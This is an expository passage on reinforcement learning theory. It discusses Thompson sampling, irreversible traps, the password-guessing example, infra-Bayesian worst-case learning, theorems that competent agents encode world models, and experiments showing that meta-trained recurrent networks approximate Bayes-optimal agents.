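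Thompson sampling escapes the dogmatic prior because it draws an environment and acts as if that environment were the true one, without weighing the threat against the possible gain. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, about one draw in a hundred is some environment other than $\nu$. Eventually the agent draws one that favours the second machine, goes there and wins, which refutes the threat. The wait depends on the prior, and if $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the agent needs about a billion draws. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in random environments as well as deterministic ones. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its total regret also grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

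We can infer little about any finite period from a guarantee about the limit. When Aslanides and colleagues ran both agents in a 10 by 10 maze with one dispenser, Thompson sampling earned less than the Bayesian agent, and its results varied more. It guessed a location for the dispenser, walked there and waited, while the Bayesian agent kept moving through tiles it hadn't visited. Thompson sampling also did nothing useful when the guessed location was more than six steps away, beyond the reach of its planner. The gap narrowed when both agents could plan ten steps ahead and had equal computing time, since Thompson sampling plans with one environment instead of the whole mixture, which takes less computation.

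### Traps

All of these remedies assume that the agent can recover from its experiments. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, action A leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and action B leads to 0 at every later step. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent must choose before it has any evidence of which world it is in. If it chooses A with probability $p$, its expected reward, as a fraction of the best possible, is $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. These fractions add up to 1, so in at least one world the agent gets no more than half. Tossing a fair coin gets exactly half in both, and no agent can guarantee more.

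The wrong choice here is a trap, an action that causes an irreversible loss of future reward. Slot machines have no traps, so a player who cares about a long enough future can test every machine many times and lose only a negligible share of the total reward. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a class of environments learnable if some family of policies has a regret that goes to zero in each of them as the agent becomes more patient, that is, as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A class that contains both of the worlds above, as AIXI's does, is not learnable, because the loss stays at one half however patient the agent is.

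Suppose the threat in the dogmatic prior is real, and trying the second slot machine ends all future reward. An agent that never leaves the first machine earns 0.1 per pull forever, the best possible result in this environment. An agent that uses Thompson sampling eventually samples a different environment, tries the second machine and never earns anything again. Any agent with a guarantee for the whole class of environments runs this risk, because it has to try the second machine in the environments where that machine is harmless. The agent can't find out whether the threat is real without trying the second machine, so it can't know beforehand whether the prior is dogmatic or prudent.

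Under asymptotic optimality, the disaster doesn't count as a failure. Once the agent is in a state where no action brings any reward, the best policy gets none either, so the agent does no worse than the best policy. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that steered into such a state would count as optimal, and think this is probably unavoidable for learning in environments that don't allow recovery. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to explore even when, by its own estimates, the actions are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, so they doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is the right standard. The upper-confidence rule for slot machines has the same weakness, since it begins by trying every machine once.

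Most proofs in reinforcement learning rule out traps by assuming that the environment is "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this assumption obviously false of the real world, where jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. Other agents make more actions irreversible because they remember them. For example, a person who has caught someone lying can't return to not knowing about the lie.

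Bayes-optimality still makes sense when there are traps. In the two worlds above, it means choosing the action that is more likely to be the good one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore attributes the problem more to the usual definition of a guarantee than to the agent. But traps make planning much harder. Even with only a few small, deterministic hypotheses, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

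One proposal is for the agent to begin by exploring only actions it already knows cannot lead into a trap. The results may show that further actions are safe, which it explores next, and so on. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this an expanding safety envelope. A walker on a frozen lake could do this by testing the ice one step ahead with a pole and stepping only where it holds. Regret is then measured against the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the agent could have discovered, so the walker incurs no regret for leaving treasure on an island surrounded by thin ice.

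Somebody has to give the method a safe starting point, and the agent has to be able to collect evidence from a distance. If the only way to test a patch of ice is to stand on it, the envelope never grows. With a rich set of hypotheses, the agent can learn only approximately what is safe, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expects that optimality guarantees will be intractable for variants that sometimes take risks. It also suggests metacognitive agents, which learn by running programs, on the assumption that most programs do no irreversible harm.

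### Passwords

Learning can be slow even in an environment that has no traps and is simple to describe. For example, a terminal might accept a 20-bit password, which the agent enters one bit at a time. The right password opens a state that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays there. A wrong password sends the agent back to the beginning, so it loses only time.

There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible passwords. If all are equally likely, an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 guesses on average, or about ten million key presses. The order of the guesses makes no difference, so no agent can do better. Yet describing the environment takes only the 20 bits of the password plus a short, fixed description of the terminal. An agent that knows the password can also get from any state to any other in at most about 40 key presses.

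*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses this game to rule out an attractive kind of theorem. One might hope that regret over $T$ steps is at most

$$C\,K^{a}\,D^{b}\,T^{c},\qquad c<1,$$

where $K$ is the environment's description length, $D$ is the time it takes to get between states, and $C$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. Simple environments that forgive mistakes would then be quick to learn. With an $n$-bit password, $K$ and $D$ grow only in proportion to $n$, while the time to find the password grows like $2^n$. Until then the agent loses 1 at every step. So over about $2^n$ steps its regret is in proportion to $T$ itself, and for long enough passwords that exceeds any bound of this form. Going from 20 bits to 30 multiplies the average number of guesses by 1,024.

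The game is slow because each guess reveals so little. A wrong guess excludes only one of about a million passwords, and the expected information gain of the first guess is about 0.00002 bits. If the terminal reported after each bit whether it was correct, a single pass through the 20 positions would reveal the whole password. That terminal has almost the same description length as the original, so how fast an agent can learn depends far more on how much its observations reveal than on description length.

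*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to treat the password as aleatoric because no method short of trying every possibility can find it. The description of an environment would have a structured part (there is a terminal, and it wants a password) and a random part (the 20 bits themselves), and the guarantee would depend on each separately. This stretches the usual meaning of "aleatoric", since one lucky guess would remove the uncertainty.

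### When the true environment is missing

The guarantees so far also assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This is almost never true for an agent that people could build, because the world is much larger than the agent and may contain the agent itself and others like it. Even AIXI has this problem, since no program can compute its behaviour, and so a world with a second AIXI in it is not among the first one's hypotheses. Leike uses an idealised device called a reflective oracle to construct a large class of hypotheses that does include agents reasoning about one another. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that many such oracles exist and all the agents must use the same one, so somebody would have had to design the agents to be compatible.

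An agent can learn well across a broad class of environments and still behave badly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example. At each step an agent picks a good action, with a loss of 0, or a bad one, with a loss of 1. It also sees a 0 or a 1, which its actions don't affect. In all of its hypotheses, the environment is a slot machine where each action produces zeros and ones with fixed probabilities. The agent plays the bad action as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches permanently to the good action when the pattern first breaks.

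This policy is excellent if one of the agent's hypotheses is true. No slot machine alternates for long, and even in the worst one the agent plays only a little over two bad actions on average. But in an environment that always alternates, the agent plays the bad action forever.

A wider class of hypotheses moves the problem to other sequences. An environment with a few hidden states can produce an alternating sequence, so an agent that considers such environments has to cope with it. But no such environment produces a sequence that shows 1 exactly at the square-free positions, those that no square number above 1 divides (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on), so the agent may have the same weakness there. This sequence follows a simple rule and could easily come up in a world where that rule matters. It is dangerous because it is almost impossible under all of the agent's hypotheses.

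Nobody would deliberately build an agent with such a weakness, and the essay describes the example as contrived. A Bayes-optimal agent would avoid some failures of this kind, but not all. Suppose the agent's observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a large reward if it plays the bad action until some later date. When that date comes, the agent receives another promise instead of the reward. If its prior gives such promises enough weight and includes no better explanation for the Morse code, the agent can keep complying for a substantial part of its life.

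AIXI's preference for simplicity may protect against this, and a partial result supports the idea. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied sequences in which every even bit follows a simple rule while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. A predictor with a simplicity prior still learns the even bits, although the whole sequence is not among its hypotheses. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* lists as an open question whether this holds if the even bits are random with a fixed bias. The result also covers only prediction. An agent that acts can be misled by hypotheses that wrongly predict good results from its actions, which a predictor never has to evaluate.

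### Preparing for the worst case

People learn that a hot stove burns without having a theory of the weather. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to give artificial agents this kind of partial knowledge. Its hypotheses, called laws, are sets of probability distributions. A law might state that touching the stove burns and leave everything else open. The agent assigns no probabilities within the set, and judges each policy by the worst case that the law $\Lambda$ allows:

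$$V_\Lambda^\pi = \min_{\mu\in\Lambda} V_\mu^\pi .$$

Suppose that under a law, machine A pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and machine B with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. An ordinary Bayesian with a uniform prior over each range estimates the probability of a payout as 0.6 for A and 0.55 for B, so it plays A. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lower bounds, 0.3 and 0.5, and plays B.

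An agent normally has many laws as hypotheses and must learn which one holds. Its regret under a law is the highest worst-case value any policy could achieve minus the worst-case value of its own policy. If the true environment obeys a law and the agent's regret under that law is at most 0.01, the agent will get at least the highest worst-case value minus 0.01, even if the law leaves most of the environment undescribed. Classes of laws about slot machines are always learnable in this sense, and so are classes of laws about environments with finitely many states if the agent can always get from any state to any other. Traps are still as much of a problem as before, because each of the two worlds with actions A and B is itself a law.

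The square-free sequence shows what the agent gains. Suppose that the agent loses 2 for each 1 it observes and loses 1 for each bad action, and that it still habitually plays the bad action while it sees this sequence. Take the law "every position divisible by 4 or 9 shows 0, and anything may happen elsewhere". An adversary bound by this law could show a 1 at every unconstrained position, which is two thirds of all positions, and the agent would lose 1.33 per step. The adversary could instead follow the square-free sequence, which has ones at about 61% of positions. The agent would then lose 1.22 per step from the observations and another 1 from its bad actions. This total is larger, so the habit gives the agent high regret under the law. An agent that has learned this law can't have the habit, even though the law describes the sequence only in part.

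If none of the agent's laws comes close to what it observes, the protection disappears. An adversary with complete control could make the agent lose 2 per step by showing only ones. If the adversary instead follows the alternating sequence to exploit the agent's first bad habit, the agent also loses 2 per step, one for the observations and one for the actions. The habit then doesn't make the worst case any worse, so low regret doesn't rule it out.

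*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the result with an agent that has learned that the stove burns and expects the worst from everything else. When the rain stops, the agent thinks this is a trick to lure it to the stove. Then it finds a coin. Together, the good weather and the coin are worth more to the agent than an unburned hand, so a malicious world would never have allowed both, and none of the agent's laws explains what has happened. Its guarantee then no longer prevents it from touching the stove.

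Adding laws that cap the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove would not solve the problem, whether the average covers a fixed period or the agent's whole life. If the period is fixed, good and bad stretches that keep getting longer will break every such law. If the average covers the agent's whole life, the laws can include ones like "the stove burns you for half your life and then turns things to gold". The agent could test that law only by spending half its life touching the stove, so the class of laws would no longer be learnable. False promises in Morse code can still fool an infra-Bayesian agent with an unlucky prior, and finding the best policy for an infra-Bayesian agent is usually intractable.

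*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a less ambitious way to do without realizability, which it calls agnostic reinforcement learning. This approach accepts a steady loss at every step, proportional to the distance between the true environment and the closest hypothesis. It therefore guarantees nearly optimal performance if the agent's model is nearly correct, but almost nothing if the model is poor. Infra-Bayesianism promises more, because a law can be exactly true while leaving out most of the world. However, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees that can so far be proved for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", and leaves open how detailed their laws would have to be.

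## Whether general competence requires a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can behave intelligently without storing predictions of what its actions will do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) grant that this view has held up well, since agents trained without an explicit model now handle many kinds of task. But they prove that an agent able to pursue enough long-term goals must have learned to predict its environment.

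Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a similar claim in 1970. People often take their "good regulator theorem" to mean that every good controller of a system has a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem guarantees only that some optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. Even a controller that takes the same action in every state meets that condition.

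### What the theorem assumes

The environment in the 2025 theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the true state and can get from any state to any other.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions deterministically based on that goal and its own history. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are chains of these, and a goal's depth is the number of simple goals in the chain. A goal may also offer alternatives. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, a competent robot finds the engineer.

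The last premise is that the agent is competent, meaning that on every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was trained or what it is made of.

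### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose that a robot stands at a lift, and that pressing the button opens the door with probability $P$. An observer who sees only the robot's choices can find out $P$ by offering it a goal with two incompatible options:

- raise the left arm, then press the button on ten occasions and have the door open at most $k$ times;
- raise the right arm, then press it on ten occasions and have the door open more than $k$ times.

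The robot's first movement commits it to one option, and an optimal robot chooses the more likely one. If $P = 0.3$, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. The robot therefore raises its right arm for every $k$ up to 2 and its left arm from 3 onwards. The observer can conclude from the switch at 3 that $P$ lies between about 0.26 and 0.36.

A less competent robot may choose the less likely option if that option's chance is at least $1-\delta$ times the other's. With $\delta = 0.1$, the switch still has to come at 3. With $\delta = 0.4$, it may come at 2, because 38% is more than 0.6 times 62%.

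More presses make the estimate sharper. Each press adds two links to the chain, one for getting to the door and pressing the button and one for the result, so $m$ presses need a goal of depth $2m+1$. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even if $\delta = 0.9$, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, the observer can still estimate $P$ to within 0.071 at depth 1,001. By repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome, the observer obtains the full table of transition probabilities, which is a world model in the ordinary sense.

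The bound can be too loose to show that an agent models rare events. If $P = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound at depth 1,001 is about 0.0015, which is larger than $P$. An agent may then treat the event as impossible and still be competent by this standard.

Brooks's advice fails on these goals because the robot has to raise an arm before it has pressed the button, so looking at the world cannot help it choose. If it could try the button a few times first, it could succeed with less knowledge.

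### Agents with a model, and agents that need none

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals built from up to 600 attempts, the mean error fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. Longer goals reduced the error up to a point. For the most experienced agents, it fell from 0.066 with up to 10 attempts to 0.034 with up to 50, and levelled off at about 0.031 from 200 onwards.

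The paper describes this error as an average over every combination of state, action and outcome. Under that definition, guessing zero for every probability would give an average error of only 0.05, because the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1. Only agents with at least 4,000 steps of experience had a lower error.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked when agents did well on average. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved that a low average failure rate is enough for a guarantee, even if the agent chooses at random. In that bound, however, the error caused by the agent's failures no longer shrinks as goals get longer.

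The experiment is weaker evidence about Brooks's view because all the agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The method therefore recovered a model that was known to be there, and it is not yet known how well the method works on an agent trained without one.

Richens and colleagues prove that purely myopic agents, which only have to bring something about with their next action, don't need a world model. If two buttons are equally likely to open a door, an agent asked to have it open at the next step can always press the left one and be optimal, whether the button works 1% or 99% of the time. We therefore can't infer anything about that probability from the agent's choice. A myopic agent needs to know at most which action is best for each goal, so Brooks's position still holds for tasks of this kind.

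### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the requirement that the agent choose deterministically. The observer now looks at the probability of each first move and finds the $k$ at which the balance tips. If $\delta$ is below 1/2, the error after $m$ attempts is at most

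$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m},\qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives about 0.12 for 50 attempts and 0.032 for 500, compared with 0.075 and 0.024 for the deterministic agent. The limit is 1/2 because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two options always has at least half the better option's chance of success, and its choices carry no information about $P$.

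Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original theorem requires the agent to be competent on all combinations such as "at most three openings in ten presses", which covers 176 sequences of results. His goals offer only two sequences, such as one opening or a run of $s$ failures. If $P = 0.2$, seven failures in a row have a probability of 0.21 and eight have 0.17. An optimal agent therefore prefers seven failures to one opening, but one opening to eight failures, and these choices place $P$ between 0.188 and 0.203. For deterministic agents with $\delta$ below 1/2, the error in the estimate of $P$ shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the original theorem's bound.

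Cifuentes's third extension allows the agent to see only part of the state, or none of it. The bound for randomised agents still holds, even in an environment where every state looks the same. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that acts at random will eventually make all the attempts it needs. It has to choose only its first move deliberately, and that choice requires knowing $P$. Cifuentes observes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in this environment would have no use for $P$, and he leaves open which probabilities an observer could still recover.

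### When somebody interferes

An agent can know every transition probability and still not know what causes what. Suppose a heater changes a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer within the same step. The transition probabilities give the chance of each pair of values, but they are consistent with either one causing the other. An agent that only has to reach various combinations of the two can ignore the difference, but it needs to know which causes which if somebody puts the thermometer in a glass of ice. Richens and colleagues use a two-variable case like this to argue that coping with altered environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unaltered one.

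The earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt, is about such alterations. An agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on other variables. Someone intervenes on the variables, for instance by fixing one at some value all or part of the time, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent has low regret under every such intervention, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility, including the directions of the causal links and the probabilities. For small regret, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

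The proof again uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain exceeds 20%. An observer tells the agent that tomorrow will follow the usual weather with probability $q$, and that otherwise an intervention will keep it dry. If the agent stops carrying the umbrella once $q$ falls below 0.5, the usual chance of rain must be 40%. Richens and Everitt's own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To judge well there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

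The theorem applies only to very robust agents, which must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones they can't observe. It also excludes tasks where the agent's decision affects the environment, which include most reinforcement learning problems. Richens and Everitt expect that they can remove that restriction. The theorem doesn't cover a few finely tuned environments either. For example, if one variable affects only how much another varies, and the best decision depends only on the second variable's average, the agent's decisions will never reveal the first variable's influence.

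An agent that meets these demands knows how its environment would respond to changes, but it doesn't need to represent uncertainty about which change has happened, because it is told. Richens and Everitt note that an agent would also need this knowledge if the changes were unannounced. It would then presumably have to work out what had changed as well, which the theorem does not cover.

### Information in a policy and a model in use

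These theorems all establish that an observer can calculate a model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues call this a world model "encoded in the agent's policy". They add that they have not shown that the agent plans with the model, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

Suppose, for example, that a robot at the lift has no model but stores the correct arm to raise for each $k$ from 0 to 10. An observer can estimate $P$ from these eleven entries. The robot can't use them to decide whether to take the stairs unless it has another entry for that question or a part that converts the table into a probability. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning many tasks could give an agent a model that supports tasks it never trained on. That depends on whether the agent can use the information, which their theorem doesn't establish.

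Information in this thin sense is still enough to support one of their main conclusions. If the available experience does not determine $P$, no training method can produce an agent that reliably makes the right choices, whether or not it has an explicit model. The difficulty of learning how the world works therefore limits model-free agents as well.

Richens and colleagues also answer the complaint that one can read a model into any behaviour. Leonard Savage's theorem on rational choice lets an observer assign beliefs, however wrong, and a utility function to any agent with consistent preferences. They point out that this might even include an agent that acts purely at random. Their own theorem recovers probabilities that have to match the real environment, and it does not apply to a random agent because such an agent fails its premise.

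Researchers test whether an agent uses a model by examining its internal state. For example, they have decoded the state of the board from a network trained on the game Othello, and changed the network's moves by altering its internal representation of the board. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds sensibly to every alteration of its internal state must already have a causal model. That warning applies to researchers who assume such responses, but making the alterations and recording what happens provides evidence that the policy alone can't. Examining the internal state may also reveal knowledge that isn't evident from the agent's choices, since an agent with a good model may plan badly and so fail the competence premise.

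### From one environment to many

An agent can be competent in one environment without a meta-level model. The 2025 theorem applies both to a robot whose designer wrote $P$ into its program and to one that learned $P$ from experience, and neither needs to represent how sure it is of $P$.

An agent new to its environment does not satisfy the theorem's premise. Suppose the button opens the door 70% of the time, and an agent with a uniform prior over that probability has never pressed it. Under this prior, every number of openings in 100 presses is equally likely, so the agent chooses "at most 60" over "more than 60". Its true chance of success is about 2%, while the other option would have given it 98%. The choice was Bayes-optimal given what the agent knew, but the agent is incompetent by the theorem's standard.

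Making the belief part of the state, as in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, would bring in uncertainty but break two of the result's premises. If the result still applied, the recovered transition probabilities would include how each observation changes the agent's beliefs, which a meta-level model should contain. But the enlarged environment has infinitely many states, because the counts that make up a belief can grow without limit. More seriously, an agent that has seen three openings and one failure can never return to having seen none. Capping the counts would fix only the first problem.

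Cifuentes's result on hidden states looks more promising, because the identity of the environment could be the hidden part. But his theorem requires every true state to be reachable from every other. If a casino gives an agent one slot machine for life, no action leads from "generous machine" to "mean machine", so the theorem does not apply. It would apply if the staff occasionally swapped the machines at random. The recoverable probabilities would then include how each type of machine pays and how often the staff swap them, so a competent agent must have some knowledge of how its environments vary. The agent still need not track which machine it is facing, because random play achieves Cifuentes's goals as well as any other strategy.

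Nayebi gets closer with a different kind of task. The agent has some history behind it and bets on whether a certain event will occur if it carries out a given series of actions. Since these results don't require reachability, the hidden state may include facts that never change. Now take two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each of which would win with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. An agent whose memory is the same after both has to bet the same way, so it must do badly after at least one of them. Nayebi proves that its average regret on such pairs, as a fraction of the best possible success, is at least

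$$\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

An example with two casinos shows how this can force an agent to have a meta-level representation. One casino has the all-or-nothing machines from the earlier example, and in the other every pull is a fair toss. The agent has played in both and now faces a new machine. It has to bet on whether the next three pulls will all give the same result. The chance of this is 1 in the first casino and 1/4 in the second. An agent that doesn't know which casino it is in does best by always betting yes. In the second casino it then wins 1/4 of the time, when betting no would win 3/4 of the time, so its regret there is 2/3. With equal visits to the two casinos, its average regret is 1/3, which is exactly Nayebi's bound for $\gamma = 0.25$. Any agent that does better must remember something about how the machines in each casino vary, although this information doesn't change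 its prediction for the next pull.

To bet correctly at even odds, an agent only needs to know whether an event's probability is above or below one half, so it doesn't have to distinguish 60% from 90%. Nayebi proves this by constructing two environments with different probabilities but the same best bets. To recover the probabilities, one can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeat the choice for $K$ lotteries with evenly spaced chances. If the average regret is $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.11. An agent that does well on these choices must have graded probabilities for what it will observe, and they must change as its history grows.

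Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes things its tasks never test. Some tasks test so little that an agent can do well without any probabilities. For example, the policy that always walks to the end of the corridor where it last found food can remember which corridor that was, but it uses no probabilities. The bets also fix the actions in advance, so the agent never has to decide what to investigate, and an agent with a perfect record on them could still explore badly. None of the bets concerns how much the agent itself would improve with practice.

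## Agents trained across many environments

An agent that must choose its own experiments could in principle plan over its beliefs, but that calculation is infeasible for most problems. Meta-training replaces the calculation with trial and error. A designer trains one agent on many tasks and rewards it according to how well it learns within each one.

### One round of meta-training

The agent is usually a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next and serves as its memory. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it updates this state and chooses actions. One round has four steps:

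1. Draw a task at random, for example a corridor with food at one end.
2. Clear the agent's memory and let it act in the task for a fixed number of steps. The agent receives its last action and reward as input, but nobody tells it which task it is in.
3. Add up the reward, and adjust the weights slightly so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.
4. Draw another task and repeat.

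With an even mix of left and right corridors, a policy that switches sides after finding nothing earns almost twice as much reward as one that always goes left, so training favours switching. A fatal mistake ends only one episode, so the agent can learn about traps that would ruin an agent with a single life.

After training, the agent's weights stay fixed and hold what it has learned about how tasks vary, while its memory holds what it has learned about the current task. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) treat the 2016 method RL² as the first landmark of this approach. Another branch, which began with the MAML algorithm, trains starting weights so that the agent can learn a new task with only a few more weight updates.

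### Why the best policy is Bayes-optimal

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain what this procedure optimises. Let $P(\theta)$ be the probability of drawing task $\theta$, and $G_n$ the total reward in the $n$-th episode. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the average over many episodes estimates the expected reward over all tasks:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n \;\approx\; \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,V_\theta^\pi .$$

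The policy that maximises the right-hand side is Bayes-optimal by definition. Its prior is simply how often the designer draws each task.

A network can learn to apply Bayes' rule without being programmed to, because the training tasks that produce the same observations occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, as the simulations do in the BAMCP planner. For example, if slot machines' win probabilities are drawn from a uniform prior, the machines that win the first pull win the second two times in three. A network that predicts payouts gets the same input after one win, whichever of these machines it faces. If its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each result, its average loss is lowest when it predicts a second win with probability 2/3. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule, so the network only has to fit the frequencies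 it encounters.

To give different answers after a win and after a loss, the network must remember which occurred. It can store just a sufficient statistic, a summary that serves the task as well as the whole history. For two slot machines, the number of wins and losses on each is enough. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor without memory, however large, cannot in general match the Bayesian predictor. If one coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 70%, a predictor without memory has to give the same forecast for the hundredth toss of both.

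The argument shows which policy is best, but training may not reach it. The network must be able to represent that policy, and the weight updates must lead to it.

### Comparing networks with exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked whether this happens in 14 tasks with solutions they could compute exactly. In ten tasks, a recurrent network predicted the next outcome in a series of random draws, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose between two slot machines, and the exact solution came from the Gittins index. Episodes lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks per task, for 10 million steps on the prediction tasks and 100 million on the slot machine tasks.

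The trained networks' predictions nearly matched the exact ones, and the networks earned almost the same reward from the slot machines as the Bayes-optimal policy. The ten networks for a task behaved differently early in training but later approached that policy in similar ways. Networks that saw only a short window of recent steps did much worse on some tasks, as expected if memory is essential.

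Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal states of the two kinds of agent. For a coin, the exact agent's state is a pair of counts, one for heads and one for tails. They trained a small network to translate the recurrent network's state into the exact agent's state, and another to do the reverse. They scored each translation in two ways. State dissimilarity measures how far the translated state is from the other agent's actual state after the same history. Output dissimilarity measures how much the behaviour changes when the other agent acts from the translated state.

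Translation from the trained network to the exact agent worked well by both measures, but in the other direction the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than necessary. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may store them differently. Twenty tosses have about a million possible sequences but only 21 possible head counts, and training does not reward a network for merging equivalent histories.

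In the slot-machine tasks, untrained networks often scored about as well on state dissimilarity as trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different internal state after each history, and a good translator can recover the counts from that state. A low score may therefore mean only that the memory preserves the history, which it can do without training.

Output dissimilarity is better evidence of how a network uses its memory. To test the translation from counts back to the network's state, the researchers set the state's main components from the counts and all others to their averages. If the network then acts correctly, those components are enough to guide its choices. Mismatches in some tasks suggest that other parts of the memory also matter there.

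### Optimal behaviour without a compact belief

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) asked whether a different training signal would produce a more compact memory. They compared two agents with nearly the same design, in which a recurrent layer feeds a narrow "bottleneck" layer that feeds the policy. Reward trains every part of the first agent, as in RL². In the second, the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and reward trains only the policy.

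The tasks included slot machines with fixed or changing payouts, a cart with a hidden goal, and a problem called Tiger. In Tiger, one door hides a treasure with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and reveals the tiger's side with 70% or 80% accuracy. At 70%, opening the opposite door after two matching reports would lose about 7 on average, while doing so after three would gain about 2. In the dynamic version, the tiger also changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step, so older reports become less reliable.

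In an "oracle" task, the agent gets six pulls on eleven machines. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the winning machine's number, so a payout of 0.3 means machine 3 is the winner. An agent that pulls the eleventh machine first and then plays the winner earns 25.55 on average, while one that tries the first ten one by one until it finds the winner earns 14.4.

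The table gives the state dissimilarity, multiplied by 100, that Kuo and colleagues measured when they translated the exact belief into each agent's bottleneck. The last column shows whether the agent trained only on reward came close to the optimal return. The agent with the prediction objective came close in every task.

| Task | Reward only | With prediction | Near-optimal on reward alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
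| Two slot machines, fixed payouts | 5.38 | 0.81 | yes |
| Two slot machines, changing payouts (symmetric version) | 2.38 | 1.09 | yes |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 4.51 | 2.97 | yes |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | 6.27 | 1.78 | yes |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% accuracy | 7.1 | 2.3 | no |
| Cart with hidden goal | 30.51 | 13.16 | yes |
| Oracle | 51.29 | 2.33 | no |

An agent can therefore act almost optimally without a compact belief state, at least in easy tasks. In the oracle task, the agent trained only on reward learned to give up some reward to consult the oracle, but it did not use the answer consistently. Prediction probably helps because an agent that has to forecast which machine will give a reward of 5 gets direct feedback on whether it has interpreted the oracle's answer correctly.

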